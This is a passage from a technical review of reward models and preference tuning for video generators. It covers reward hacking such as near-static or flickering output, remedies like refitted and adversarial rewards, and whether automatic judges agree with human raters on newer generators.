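### From research methods to a production system

Commercial systems combine several of these methods. Xue, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation*, describe a complete pipeline from the Chinese retailer JD.com and its academic partners. It has four stages:

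1. Supervised tuning on curated videos removes the most common failures and gives reinforcement learning a stable starting point.
2. GRPO trains the generator with four reward models, for the look of the whole video, the look of single frames, motion and text alignment. Each prompt has one step at which the procedure adds noise, and all other steps are fixed. This saves computing and gives the reward models cleaner videos to score. There is no KL penalty.
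3. GRPO trains a language model to rewrite users' prompts while the generator stays fixed. The rewards are for text alignment, visual appeal and a valid format.
4. Distillation produces a faster generator, which needs only a few denoising steps and creates frames in order. It trains on its own earlier frames, including their errors, because it will have to build on them in use.

Xue and colleagues asked artists to rate the new videos as better than, the same as or worse than the old ones. The second stage improved the overall result by 31 percent, and the prompt rewriter added another 20 percent. Such figures are usually the share of wins minus the share of losses, so 31 percent could mean 50 wins, 31 ties and 19 losses in 100 comparisons. The paper doesn't report the number of artists or prompts. It also doesn't include this comparison for the distilled generator, so some of the preference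 gains may be lost in the last stage.

Visual and motion quality improved much more than text alignment. Xue and colleagues attribute the difference to an inaccurate reward model for text alignment. Their weights probably contributed too, since they were chosen mainly to improve visual quality.

Meituan's *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) also describes combining several rewards, using GRPO with separate reward models for visual quality, motion and text alignment. The method calculates an advantage for each reward and then takes their weighted sum. If motion scores in a group range from 0.2 to 0.8 and text scores only from 0.51 to 0.54, adding the raw scores would make text alignment almost irrelevant. Separate advantages prevent this, but they also amplify small differences in text alignment that may be meaningless. Training on a single reward led to reward hacking, and combining rewards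 reduced it.

*Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026), an October report on a generator that produces video with sound, lists eight rewards in three groups. The video rewards affect only the picture, the audio rewards affect only the sound, and the synchronisation rewards affect both. Of the two video rewards, HPSv3, an image reward model, has a weight of 1.5, and the reward model from VideoAlign has a weight of 1. Image preferences therefore still shape new video generators, even though video reward models are available.

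*Helios* (2026) tried reward-based training for a generator that makes long videos in real time, but abandoned the approach. Its distillation process gave more weight to videos with high VideoAlign motion scores. The generator's videos flickered severely, and their scores for visual appeal and match with the prompt fell. Motion quality was the only reward, so this may be the same problem that *LongCat-Video Technical Report* describes, though the distillation method could also be responsible.

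## Why can the reward rise while the videos get worse?

A reward model learns from a fixed collection of labelled videos, most of them from older generators. Training a new generator to maximise the reward can soon produce videos unlike any in that collection. The reward model still scores these videos, but its scores stop tracking quality, so the reward can rise while the videos get worse. Reward hacking is therefore largely a failure of the reward model to generalise.

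*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey mostly about language models, connects this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, the score and real quality usually rise together. They stop rising together when the generator starts producing kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's data.

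Even a very rare error in the reward model can make the reward rise while the videos get worse. Suppose the original generator makes a certain kind of broken clip once in 10,000 tries, and the reward model wrongly scores it 10 points above every other clip. Under the formula for ideal preference tuning, a generator tuned with $\beta=10$ makes such clips about three times in 10,000. With $\beta=1$, they make up 69 percent of its output. Testing the reward model on 1,000 of the original generator's clips would probably miss the problem, because the sample would most likely contain none of these broken clips.

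A reward model can also be wrong about ordinary videos, for instance if it has learned annotators' bias towards clips with little movement. Training it on new videos labelled in the same way wouldn't correct that bias.

### Stillness, flicker and deformed objects

Near-motionless video is the best-documented form of reward hacking in video generators. *GraftOOD* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) trained the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1 on HPSv3, an image reward model. The reward rose from 4.70 to 8.10, while VBench's dynamic degree, the percentage of test videos with clear movement, fell from 48.6 to 4.9. HPSv3 scores single frames, so it couldn't detect the loss of movement. But VideoReward's motion quality score, which uses the whole clip, also rose, from −0.34 to 0.47. Training a generator directly on that motion score also reduced the movement in its videos.

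In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested the same score on edited videos. They made three copies of each video: two with repeated frames, to make the movement stutter, and one frozen on the first frame. In 98 percent of cases, VideoReward gave one of these copies a higher motion score than the original. The frozen copies had the highest average score, despite VideoReward's instructions to mark down static videos.

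In the same study, 25 people compared originals with stuttering copies and preferred the originals in 96 to 98 percent of votes. The reward model's scores therefore don't reflect a human preference for videos with little movement. But the raters may have disliked the stutter more than the loss of movement, and they did not see the frozen copies.

Li, Gao and colleagues also trained an editing model on a combined reward for following the instruction, preserving the source video and staying consistent over time, and motion fell by 61 percent. Using the same reward to choose among ordinary outputs caused no comparable loss, probably because none of those outputs was nearly static. Training, unlike selection, can make a generator produce videos outside its ordinary range. But training a different generator, CogVideoX-2B, on this reward increased motion by 19 percent.

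Rewarding movement can cause flicker. In *SHIFT*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Video Diffusion, which animates a still image, to produce motion more like that in real footage. With a reward that covered only neighbouring frames, VBench's motion score rose from 85.9 to 91.0, but its appearance score fell from 83.7 to 81.6. They suggest that flickering textures can satisfy such a reward without any real movement.

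*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) reports that a video generator trained with the image reward model PickScore soon did worse than the original. One trained with VideoReward improved at first and then declined. *Diffusion-DRF* also describes changes of style and visible distortions.

The most detailed evidence on over-stylised looks and deformed objects comes from still images, so it applies only indirectly to video. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on several rewards in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. HPS, which predicts human preferences, led to over-saturated colours. A reward from an object detector led to plain scenes built around a few objects. Every reward they tried, including a combination of these two, produced deformities such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

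Hong and colleagues then collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had such a defect. HPS scored the intact image higher in 108 pairs, which is close to chance, and a common aesthetic score did so in only 84. Training on these scores therefore does little to discourage deformities. Video generators may well have the same problem, since some, such as Kandinsky 6.0 Video, also train on image preference scores.

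### How a fixed latent reward fails

*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) followed the process step by step in the same small version of Wan 2.1. Like the latent reward model of Mi and colleagues, its reward model adds a small network to the generator's early layers. This network, the reward head, gives scores between 0 and 1. Su and colleagues trained the head on preference pairs, froze it and then trained the generator to raise the score.

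With no other restraint, the score approached its maximum within about 20 updates. The videos began to blur around update 15, showed a grid pattern by update 24 and collapsed by update 100. Su and colleagues then added the ordinary training loss on existing videos, which slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

| Update | Reward | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
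| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

In the movement test, which used 72 videos, the number of moving videos fell from 49 to 20. Subject consistency rose because a subject that stays still hardly changes from frame to frame.

To find the cause, Su and colleagues examined the features that the reward head uses, comparing 256 generated videos with 256 real ones at the same noise level. They measured each video's distance to its ten nearest neighbours within its own group. For generated videos, this distance fell from 1.16 times that of real videos to 0.74 times, so they had become more alike. In a larger sample, only 1.3 percent of a video's nearest neighbours belonged to the other group. Nearly all the generated videos got high scores, and they clustered beyond the high-scoring end of the real ones, where the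 reward head had no training examples.

This is good evidence that the generator had started producing videos on which the score was untested. It is weaker evidence that this shift explains the whole failure, because generated videos already scored higher than real ones before training (0.67 against 0.55). Part of the rise in reward may also come from changes in the reward model itself. The reward head uses the generator's own layers, so every update to the generator also changes how the reward model processes a video.

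Su and colleagues give three reasons why latent rewards are easy to exploit. Tiny changes in the compressed values can raise the score, there is no decoder between the generator and the reward model, and the gradient passes through only one denoising step.

Two tables in the paper conflict at update 500, so those results need some caution. The table above gives a dynamic degree of 54.17 and an imaging quality of 67.07, so movement had declined but the picture had barely changed. The other gives 67.06 and 60.01 for the fixed reward, which is the opposite pattern. The figures may come from different runs, but Su and colleagues don't explain the difference. Both tables show damage, but they don't establish whether movement or imaging quality declines first.

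### Refitting the reward model

CoRe, a proposed remedy, keeps training the reward head on the generator's latest output. In each round, it updates the head ten times while the generator stays fixed, then updates the generator once while the head stays fixed.

The head learns from three videos for the same prompt: a good real video, a poor real video (one that is static or unsteady, for example) and a newly generated one. With $\ell$ for the score before its conversion to the 0-to-1 range, the loss is

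$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{head}}=-\log\sigma(\ell_{\text{good}}-\ell_{\text{generated}})-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\ell_{\text{good}}-\ell_{\text{poor}})$$

Both terms are Bradley-Terry losses that treat the good video as the preferred one. With the first term alone, the head could learn only to recognise generated footage, perhaps by traces that no viewer would notice. The second term also trains it to distinguish good videos from poor ones.

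The generator's main loss is $\max(0,\ \ell_{\text{good}}-\ell_{\text{generated}})$. If the good video scores 1.2 and the generated one 0.9, the loss is 0.3. If the generated one scores 1.3, the loss is zero, and raising the score further doesn't reduce it. The loss was zero on 44 percent of the generator's updates. The ordinary training loss on real videos also constrains the generator, as does a term that pulls the features of each generated video towards those of the matching good one.

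Refitting alone was not enough. In a version with a fixed target score and no feature anchor, dynamic degree rose to 89.7 by update 300 and then fell to 19.4 by update 750. The target was 0.9, but the refitted head scored nearly every video at about 0.55, so the generator never reached the target and training kept pushing it towards a higher score. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn of a related risk, that a reward model and a generator that adapt to each other may settle on shared errors unless outside preference data correct them.

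The full method raised the VBench total from 83.96 to 84.92, mostly because the videos matched their prompts better. On VBench-2.0, the controllability score rose from 33.8 to 38.3 and the physics score from 60.0 to 61.0. Training took about eight hours of GPU time, which is very little for this kind of work.

The main loss was in subject consistency, which fell from 96.35 to 92.89. The increase in moving videos explains only part of this drop. Consistency also fell among moving videos alone, from 0.95 to 0.90, so people and objects changed more as they moved. Imaging quality fell too.

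The paper's appendix makes the gains less certain. It lists the scores of every run, but the main result isn't among them. Two runs with the same training objective and number of updates scored worse than the main result.

| VBench measure | Original generator | CoRe, main result | CoRe, two runs in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic degree | 68.1 | 86.7 | 81.9 and 84.7 |
| Imaging quality | 67.9 | 64.4 | 61.2 and 61.5 |
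| Aesthetic quality | 60.3 | 64.5 | 59.4 and 58.7 |
| Subject consistency | 96.4 | 92.9 | 91.4 and 91.2 |
| Average of six measures | 81.4 | 84.1 | 81.0 and 81.4 |

The added movement appears in all three runs, but the gain in the average appears only in the main result.

Su and colleagues describe the good and poor videos in CoRe's training data as real, but they come from VideoDPO, whose pairs are generated videos ranked by an automatic score modelled on VBench. If CoRe used those pairs unchanged, its reward contains no direct human judgments, and VBench is not an independent test of the result. Su and colleagues also tested only one small generator and used no human raters.

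### Staying close to a trusted model

The KL penalty depends on the reference model being sound and the reward being reliable for videos like those the reference model makes. In image experiments, *Flow-GRPO* (2025) found that removing the penalty damaged image quality when the reward was for correct composition or legible text. When the reward was PickScore, measured quality didn't fall, but the images became much less varied. The paper suggests that the quality measures overlapped too much with PickScore to detect a difference.

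The penalty applies to good and bad changes alike. If the reference model makes fairly static videos, a move towards livelier ones can be penalised as much as a move towards blur. *GARDO* (2025), which also studies images, therefore applies the penalty only to the samples on which several reward models disagree most. Penalising about 10 percent of samples was enough to prevent reward hacking in its experiments. This should work less well if all the reward models make the same mistake.

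A strong restraint can also look successful because the generator has learned less. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) accounts for this in its image experiments by comparing methods at the same reward. For video, Ye and colleagues varied the weight of ordinary training on real footage relative to the reward. With the lowest weight, the reward rose by 2.7 over nine epochs, and Fréchet video distance, which measures how much a group of generated videos differs from real ones, grew by 44 percent. With the highest weight, the reward rose by only 0.5 and the distance grew by 5 percent. Much of the protection therefore came from pursuing the reward less strongly.

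### Updating the reward and adding examples

Ye and colleagues' main method, SHIFT, uses real footage as its standard for motion. It has two reward models, one based on how pixels move between neighbouring frames and the other on how points move through the whole clip. Both learn to tell real videos from generated ones, and they keep training on the generator's newest videos. These adversarial updates resemble CoRe's refitting, but SHIFT's generator receives only the scores, not their gradients.

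Two runs differed only in whether the reward models were updated, so they give clearer evidence for updating the reward than CoRe does. With fixed reward models, the reward rose from −5.15 to −2.22, while the overall VBench score fell from 84.76 at epoch 7 to 81.90 at epoch 9. With updated reward models, VBench stayed between 84.6 and 84.8. But the original generator already scored 84.41, so the updates mainly prevented a decline. The reward also contains no human preferences, and people don't necessarily like motion that looks real.

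Fu and colleagues assume instead that developers can find good examples. In some training groups, they replaced some of the generator's own videos with examples from public datasets and stronger generators, including Seedance and Kling. Dynamic degree, a measure of movement, was 44.4, compared with 4.9 for training on the reward alone, but it was still slightly below the original generator's level. HPSv3 fell from 8.10 to 7.32. They selected the public examples by HPSv3 score, so these examples may share some of the bias they are supposed to correct.

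If developers know the fault, they can train the reward model to detect it. Li, Gao and colleagues gave their reward model the differences between neighbouring frames as an extra input. They trained it to score original videos above both stilled copies and copies with random jitter, so that it wouldn't simply reward more movement. When they trained the same editing model on this reward, motion stayed almost unchanged. Making a reward model larger is a less targeted approach. Lian and colleagues saw gains when they increased theirs from one to eight billion parameters, but diminishing returns at 14 billion.

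### Rewards with a right answer

For some tasks, a program can check the result. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Wan-R1*, trained a five-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2 to make videos of an object finding its way through a maze. A tracker extracts the object's path from the video, and a program compares it with the known solution:

$$R=0.3\,R_{\text{exact}}+0.5\,R_{\text{steps}}+0.2\,R_{\text{maze}}$$

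$R_{\text{exact}}$ is 1 if the whole path is correct and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{steps}}$ is the share of the path completed before the first mistake. $R_{\text{maze}}$ measures how well the maze keeps its shape, and is included because a generator could otherwise "solve" a maze by removing a wall. If the solution has ten steps, the object goes wrong at the seventh and the maze stays intact, the reward is $0+0.5\times0.6+0.2=0.5$.

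After training on example solutions, the generator found the exact path in 33.3 percent of regular mazes. Reinforcement learning with the checkable reward raised this to 61.1 percent, while using the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to score whether each video solved the maze lowered it to 11.1 percent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave one visibly glitchy video a perfect score, with the explanation that it contained "no glitches, noise, or artifacts". A stronger model might have judged the videos better, but the result shows that training can make a generator much worse at solving mazes when the score responds to confident-looking movement instead of the correct path.

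The checkable reward had problems too. On irregular mazes with curved paths, exact solutions fell from 56.9 to 47.9 percent. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, they rose from 4.2 to 30.6 percent, but the score for keeping the maze intact fell from 94.1 to 73.0. The reward included both but gave more weight to correct paths, and the generator may have improved the paths partly by letting the maze change. The method also requires a known solution, so it can't score a clip of a woman jogging on a beach, which has no single correct version.

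### What automatic measures can detect

Most of this evidence comes from automatic measures, which also miss some faults. The CoRe version that ended with a dynamic degree of 19.4 scored higher than the original generator on VBench's measures of subject consistency, background consistency and smoothness. Fréchet video distance can also improve when videos move less. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion on real videos without a reward, the distance improved from 396 to 323, while the share of moving videos fell by half. Dynamic degree detects the loss of movement, but a higher value doesn't show that the added movement is natural or even coherent.

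A second reward model is a weak check if it has similar biases. Fu and colleagues did not train on VisionReward, yet its score also rose as their generator's videos lost movement. It is more informative when measures disagree, as VideoReward and VBench did about the scheduled version of Flow-DPO.

Developers can also damage a video in a known way and check whether its score falls. Li, Gao and colleagues did this with their stilled copies and with videos whose motion came from another clip. VideoReward's motion score matched the majority human judgement in only 23 percent of these comparisons, while their own reward model matched it in 87 percent. These tests are easy to run, but they only cover faults that someone has thought of. People still have to watch the videos to find unexpected faults and to decide whether CoRe's added movement is worth the loss of consistency.

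## Do the gains hold for independent raters and newer generators?

A test is circular when the same reward model labels the training pairs and scores the result, as VideoReward did in Liu and colleagues' main Flow-DPO experiment. Suppose a reward model scores videos with saturated colours slightly too high, and tuning changes only the colours. The tuned generator's video might then score higher in 80 of 100 comparisons, while viewers prefer it in only 50.

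Human raters are a better check, but if the people who labelled the training pairs also judge the result, their tastes count twice. For this reason *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, uses five expert raters who took no part in labelling the training data. They see two anonymised videos side by side in random order, and at least three raters must agree on a win, a loss or a tie. If they split two, two and one, a second panel decides. The experts weigh consistency over time, match with the prompt and overall quality, which are much like the criteria in annotation guidelines, so this still isn't a test with ordinary viewers.

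### Sixteen raters, 600 pairs

*Diffusion-DRF* includes a human test and a comparable automatic one. Its researchers tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1, then made three pairs of videos for each of 200 VideoGen-Eval prompts. Each pair had one video from the original generator and one from the tuned generator, both started from the same random seed. Sixteen annotators judged all 600 pairs without knowing which generator had made which video. They considered only how faithfully each video followed the prompt, and called a tie when neither was clearly better. The automatic evaluator, VideoReward, which the paper calls VideoAlign, also compared the two generators on VideoGen-Eval prompts.

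| Judge | Tuned generator better | Tie | Original better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 29.0% | 54.0% | 17.0% |
| VideoAlign | 53.3% | 11.0% | 35.7% |

Excluding ties, people preferred the tuned generator in 63.0 percent of pairs, and VideoAlign scored it higher in 59.9 percent. The two therefore agree on which generator is better and roughly on how often it wins, but they may disagree about particular videos. Two judges who favoured the tuned generator at these rates but decided independently would pick the same winner in only 53 percent of pairs.

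The gap in ties matters more for interpreting published win rates. VideoAlign scores gave a winner in 89 percent of pairs, while raters chose one in 46 percent. People saw an improvement in fewer than a third of the comparisons, although the VideoAlign win rate of 53 percent suggests that the tuned generator is visibly better for most prompts. Part of the gap arises because *Diffusion-DRF* counts a VideoAlign result as a tie only when the scores differ by less than 0.2, and a wider margin would have produced more ties. VideoAlign also scores how a video looks and moves, so if the automatic figures are for its overall score, they measure something slightly different from what the raters judged.

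The raters' preference is probably real but modest. The tuned generator led by 12 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 19 that accounts for the 9,600 judgments covering only 200 prompts and 16 people. If the judgments had all been independent, the margin of error would have been little more than one point. The raters agreed well with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72), perhaps because they answered a single, fairly concrete question. The split resembles the one Wang, Qian and colleagues found for their region-weighted version of GRPO.

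However, the study is weak evidence about training on human preferences, because *Diffusion-DRF* doesn't use any. Its training signal comes from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model whose weights stay fixed. Qwen receives the video and yes-or-no questions about the prompt, physical plausibility and visual quality. Training adjusts the generator to make Qwen more likely to give the expected answers and short explanations. The human test is therefore better evidence of how well VideoAlign judges a generator trained without its scores than of how training on those scores affects a generator.

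*Diffusion-DRF* also trains Wan 2.1 with preference-based methods, but evaluates them only automatically. Wan 2.1 scored 52.99 on VBench-2.0 before this training. Training on VideoAlign's scores raised this to 53.55 and *Diffusion-DRF*'s own method raised it to 55.38, while Flow-DPO lowered it to 50.27 and PickScore to 49.62. These are each method's best results at any point in training. By this measure, Flow-DPO's gain on the generator of Liu and colleagues didn't carry over to Wan 2.1. This result calls for some caution because the researchers ran each rival method only once and were promoting their own, and because VBench-2.0 doesn't measure what people prefer.

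### From old clips to new ones

A reward model must also keep working as generators improve. Liu and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks. Arena visitors judged the clips in GenAI-Bench, which come mostly from generators that predate OpenAI's Sora and last 2 to 2.5 seconds at around 320 × 512 resolution. Hired annotators labelled the team's own benchmark, VideoGen-RewardBench. Its clips come from twelve newer generators, last four to six seconds and have a higher resolution. The table shows how often each reward model picked the better video overall, leaving out ties.

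| Reward model | GenAI-Bench (older) | VideoGen-RewardBench (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 49.84% | 50.30% |
| VideoScore | 71.69% | 50.22% |
| LiFT | 58.39% | 57.26% |
| VisionReward | 72.41% | 67.59% |
| VideoReward | 72.89% | 73.59% |

VideoScore was trained mainly on videos from older generators, and its accuracy fell to chance on newer ones. This is good evidence that a reward model can become useless within one or two generations of video models. But the benchmarks also differ in clip length, resolution and raters, so the age of the generators may not explain the whole drop. LiFT's low scores on both benchmarks are more simply explained by its coarse scale. It gives whole-number scores from 1 to 3, so many pairs tie, and Liu and colleagues broke ties at random.

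VideoReward's nearly equal results on the two benchmarks are only limited evidence of successful transfer. Its training data included six generators from before Sora and six from after, so neither benchmark tests it on generators from an unfamiliar era. On GenAI-Bench, Liu and colleagues used only its text alignment score because the clips' looks and motion were so different from those in the training data. The 72.89 percent is therefore no evidence that its visual and motion scores work on older clips.

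The newer benchmark comes from the same team as the reward model. *VR-Thinker* argues that it still counts as out-of-distribution (unlike the training data) because Liu and colleagues built it separately from the training set. The prompts and videos do differ, but the annotators judged the same three qualities by the same guidelines, so a reward model trained on the team's data has already learned how the team wants videos judged. The result supports the claim that VideoReward works on new prompts and videos from generators of its own period, but it doesn't show that VideoReward would work equally well on later generators or agree with raters who follow other rules.

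Lian and colleagues got less favourable results when they tested several reward models on videos labelled by their own annotators. VideoReward was right 54.4 percent of the time on the test set that matched their training data and 71.6 percent on one that didn't. VideoScore, the supposedly outdated model, scored 62.3 and 67.1 percent, so it did better on the first set. VideoReward also did worse on the single-generator pairs of Wu, Kag and colleagues. A reward model's measured accuracy depends heavily on who chose and labelled the pairs.

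### Judging the video or recognising the generator

A reward model can also do well on these benchmarks without judging the individual video. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, October 2026) showed that the names of the two generators alone, without any information from the videos, predict 74.1 percent of GenAI-Bench's labels. That is about as good as VideoReward's 72.89 percent. The shortcut works because some generators are much better than others. It would fail on a new generator, and it is useless in training, where the videos being compared usually all come from one generator.

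Li, He and colleagues therefore built pairs of clips that differ in a known way. They took clips from the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2, a newer generator than any in VideoReward's training data, and made a worse version of each. For some, they cut the clip into six segments and shuffled them, or repeated frames so that the movement stuttered. For others, they changed one detail of the prompt, used 8 denoising steps instead of 50, or gave the prompt to a smaller generator. The original counts as the better clip by construction, so the 8,000 pairs needed no labels. Raters checked 45 pairs of each kind to confirm that the damage was visible.

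| Change to the clip | VideoReward | VideoScore | PickScore | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments shuffled | 60.8 | 49.5 | 45.0 | 100 |
| Frames repeated | 71.6 | 39.8 | 54.2 | 93 |
| One detail of the prompt changed | 74.1 | 49.6 | 78.0 | 98 |
| Fewer denoising steps | 78.5 | 80.5 | 68.0 | 84 |
| Generator with 5 billion parameters | 77.9 | 81.5 | 89.6 | 98 |
| Generator with 1.3 billion parameters | 64.9 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 100 |
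| Average of all eight changes | 73.3 | 66.2 | 69.7 | 96.4 |

The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the original clip got the higher score. VideoReward has the best average of the nine reward models tested, which is encouraging for a model trained on 2024 generators. But these pairs are easy for people to judge, so 73 percent is less impressive here than on a benchmark where annotators often disagree.

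VideoScore's collapse was only partial. It still distinguishes Wan 2.2 from a smaller generator about 80 percent of the time, but it fails when the difference is more specific, such as a changed detail or frames in the wrong order. PickScore, which scores still images, was better than VideoReward at distinguishing strong generators from weak ones but worse than chance on shuffled clips.

Giving the reward models more frames did little to help them detect the shuffled clips. VideoReward improved to 66.1 percent, but the average gain across eleven models, including two general vision-language models, was only 1.5 points. Rankings on existing benchmarks didn't predict which models would detect the shuffling, but with only nine reward models in that comparison, a moderate relationship could easily have been missed. Shuffled segments are also an artificial fault, and a reward model that misses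 them may still detect the kinds of bad motion that generators actually produce. VideoReward scored much higher, at 84.7 percent, on clips in which Li, He and colleagues had used Wan 2.2 to regenerate the motion between fixed frames.

### Newer generators, longer clips and sound

Test sets with newer generators appeared in 2026, but they tend to be small or to measure preferences indirectly. *WorldJen* (2026) collected human preferences on videos from six generators, including Veo 3.1 Fast, Kling 2.6 Pro and LTX-2. Each generator made one video for each of 50 prompts, for a total of 300. Most of the videos date from March 2026, before Kling 4.0.

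*WorldReasonBench* (2026) covers more generators, with about 6,000 pairs drawn from 1,400 videos by eleven models. Fifteen trained annotators rated each video from 1 to 5 on reasoning (whether events unfold as they should), consistency over time and looks. The benchmark weighted these ratings 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and treated the video with the higher total in each pair as the preferred one. For example, a video rated 5 for reasoning and 3 for the other two qualities gets 3.8, so it beats a video rated 3 for reasoning and 4 for the other two, which gets 3.6. The annotators did not compare the videos directly, and a viewer might well choose the second. The benchmark can therefore show whether an automatic judge agrees with the weighted ratings, but these may differ from the choices people would make.

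Longer clips remain largely untested. The clips in VideoGen-RewardBench last at most six seconds, and those in *WorldJen* about five, or eight for Veo. *Diffusion-DRF* gives its vision-language model 10 frames from a 49-frame clip, or about one in five. For a clip ten times as long, 10 frames would be about one in fifty, and the paper warns that such sparse sampling could miss actions with several stages or effects that appear late. At VideoReward's fixed sampling rate, a one-minute clip would need 120 frames. Even a reward model that could process them all would have learned from people who watched a few seconds at a time and had little chance to notice a face that slowly changes or a story that stops making sense.

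Another gap is sound, which neither the human nor the automatic evaluation in *WorldJen* takes into account, even though some of the videos have it. Viewers who prefer one silent clip to another may change their minds when they hear that its footsteps are out of time. The Kandinsky 6.0 team trains on separate rewards for sound, but that doesn't show whether preferences learned from silent video still hold when sound is added.

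### Editing as a harder test

The evidence is better for video editing, in which a model changes an existing video according to an instruction. Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 5,049 edits from commercial and open-source systems for *VEFX-Bench*. Annotators rated each edit from 1 to 4 on whether it follows the instruction, how good it looks and whether it leaves everything else unchanged. For example, if the instruction is to turn an apple into a banana and the model returns the original video, the edit scores 1 for following the instruction and 4 on the other two. A reward model that judged only how the finished video looks would therefore give this failed edit a high score.

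Gao and colleagues then compared automatic judges with the annotators' average ratings on 849 edits.

| Judge | Rank correlation with people | Correct order within a group |
|---|---|---|
| VE-Bench, built on 2024 editing models | 0.214 | 66.5% |
| EditReward, for edited images | 0.558 | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model | 0.752 | not reported |
| VEFX-Reward, trained on these data | 0.780 | 87.2% |

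The last column covers pairs of edits made to the same video with the same instruction. It somewhat overstates every judge's accuracy, because a pair that people rated equally counts as correct whatever the judge answers.

VE-Bench's weak correlation resembles VideoScore's failure on newer clips. VE-Bench was trained on edits from eight open-source editors built on Stable Diffusion, and the newer edits are very different. EditReward did better overall, but its visual quality score correlated negatively (−0.211) with people's ratings of how the edited videos looked. Image preferences were therefore a poor guide to how edited videos look to people.

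VEFX-Reward's lead is weaker evidence of transfer. Gao and colleagues included the same editing systems in both the training and test data, which gives VEFX-Reward an advantage over the older judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close without that advantage, so a strong general model may be the safer choice when an editor is too new to have any labelled data. But general models aren't reliably good at this, as Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a correlation of only 0.383 on the same edits.

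### Fitting the reward model to the generator

Developers who can't label new data for every generator can try to make better use of the labelled data they have. In *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation*, Weng, Liang and colleagues (2026) address a related mismatch between real and generated videos. They want to strengthen an attribute, such as a Japanese anime style, and have real videos labelled as anime or not. A reward model trained on these may be unreliable for generated videos, which look different. Their method, Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling (GARM), keeps the labels and changes how often training uses each real video.

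First, the generator makes 5,000 pairs of reference videos. Both videos in a pair have the same prompt and random seed, but only one prompt asks for anime. The method then measures how far each real video $x$ is from the ordinary references and from the anime references:

$$d_s(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{u\in\mathrm{kNN}(x,\mathcal{A}_s)}\left(1-\hat h(x)^\top \hat h(u)\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_s$ is one of the two sets of references, $\hat h$ is a normalised list of numbers describing a video, and the sum runs over the $k$ nearest references. The distance is zero when the descriptions are identical. Each set has its own limit, based on the typical distance between its references. If the limit for the anime references is 0.40, a real anime video at a distance of 0.30 counts as similar to what the generator can make, but one at 0.55 does not.

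Real anime videos within the limit make up 40 percent of the training examples, other anime videos 10 percent, and non-anime videos the remaining half. The method drops non-anime videos that lie near the anime references but not near the ordinary ones, because their labels are doubtful. It also looks for non-anime videos that match an anime video in subject, scene and movement but not in style. Without them, a reward model might learn to recognise, for example, city streets at night instead of anime style, if such streets are common in anime.

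Weng and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1 using several such reward models, changing only how they chose the training examples. The rewards are designed to level off near a target taken from real anime videos, to limit the shift that training itself causes.

| Training examples for the reward model | Anime strength | Unwanted anime | VideoScore2 average | Dynamic degree |
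|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 59.3 | 0 | 3.88 | 21.2 |
| Ordinary real data | 68.6 | 0.028 | 3.97 | 13.5 |
| Matched to the generator only | 69.2 | 0.005 | 3.91 | 9.0 |
| Full GARM | 68.7 | 0.010 | 4.00 | 14.5 |

"Unwanted anime" is the rise in the anime score on prompts that don't ask for anime. Matching made little difference to the strength of the style when prompts asked for it, since ordinary real data worked almost as well. Its clearest benefit was that the style spread less to other prompts. All the tuned generators made fewer videos with clear movement when asked for anime, and on ordinary prompts full GARM also had less movement than the version trained on ordinary real data (30.5 against 36.5).

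These results all come from automatic evaluation. VideoScore2 is a learned reward model, and the evaluator that measured anime strength was also used to choose which checkpoint to keep from each training run, though on different prompts. GARM addresses the gap between real and generated videos for a named attribute, not the gap between old and new generators or between groups of raters. The same matching could in principle find the pairs in an old preference dataset that most resemble a new generator's output. Developers would then only need to make new reference videos, which is much cheaper than hiring annotators. But this can't help if the old dataset contains nothing similar.

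Li, He and colleagues instead made 160,000 new training pairs from the newer generator itself, using the same kinds of damage as in their benchmark. They trained a reward model on these pairs, without any human preference labels, from the same base model as VideoReward. It was 3.8 points more accurate than VideoReward on human comparisons from VBench-2.0, and human raters preferred a generator trained on its scores to one trained on VideoReward's. Training VideoReward further on the new pairs raised its accuracy on VBench-2.0 from 56.3 to 63.5 percent, so the new pairs can complement human preference labels.

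This is the most direct evidence that developers can update a reward model cheaply when a new generator arrives. The method always treats the undamaged clip as the better one, so its pairs can teach a reward model to notice stuttering, missing details and the output of weaker generators, but not to predict which of two good clips people would rather watch.

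## Do preferred videos show better physics and more convincing emotion?

Preference tuning could improve qualities that annotators weren't asked to judge, if the clips they prefer also tend to be better in those respects. This seems plausible for physics. People watch things fall, pour and break all their lives, so a ball that stops in mid-air may put off viewers who couldn't name the physical law it violates. But viewers might miss the error or not mind it if the clip is beautiful enough.

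Emotion is the cleaner test of the two, since VideoAlign's guidelines cover physical laws but not convincing emotion.

### Physics and visual appeal

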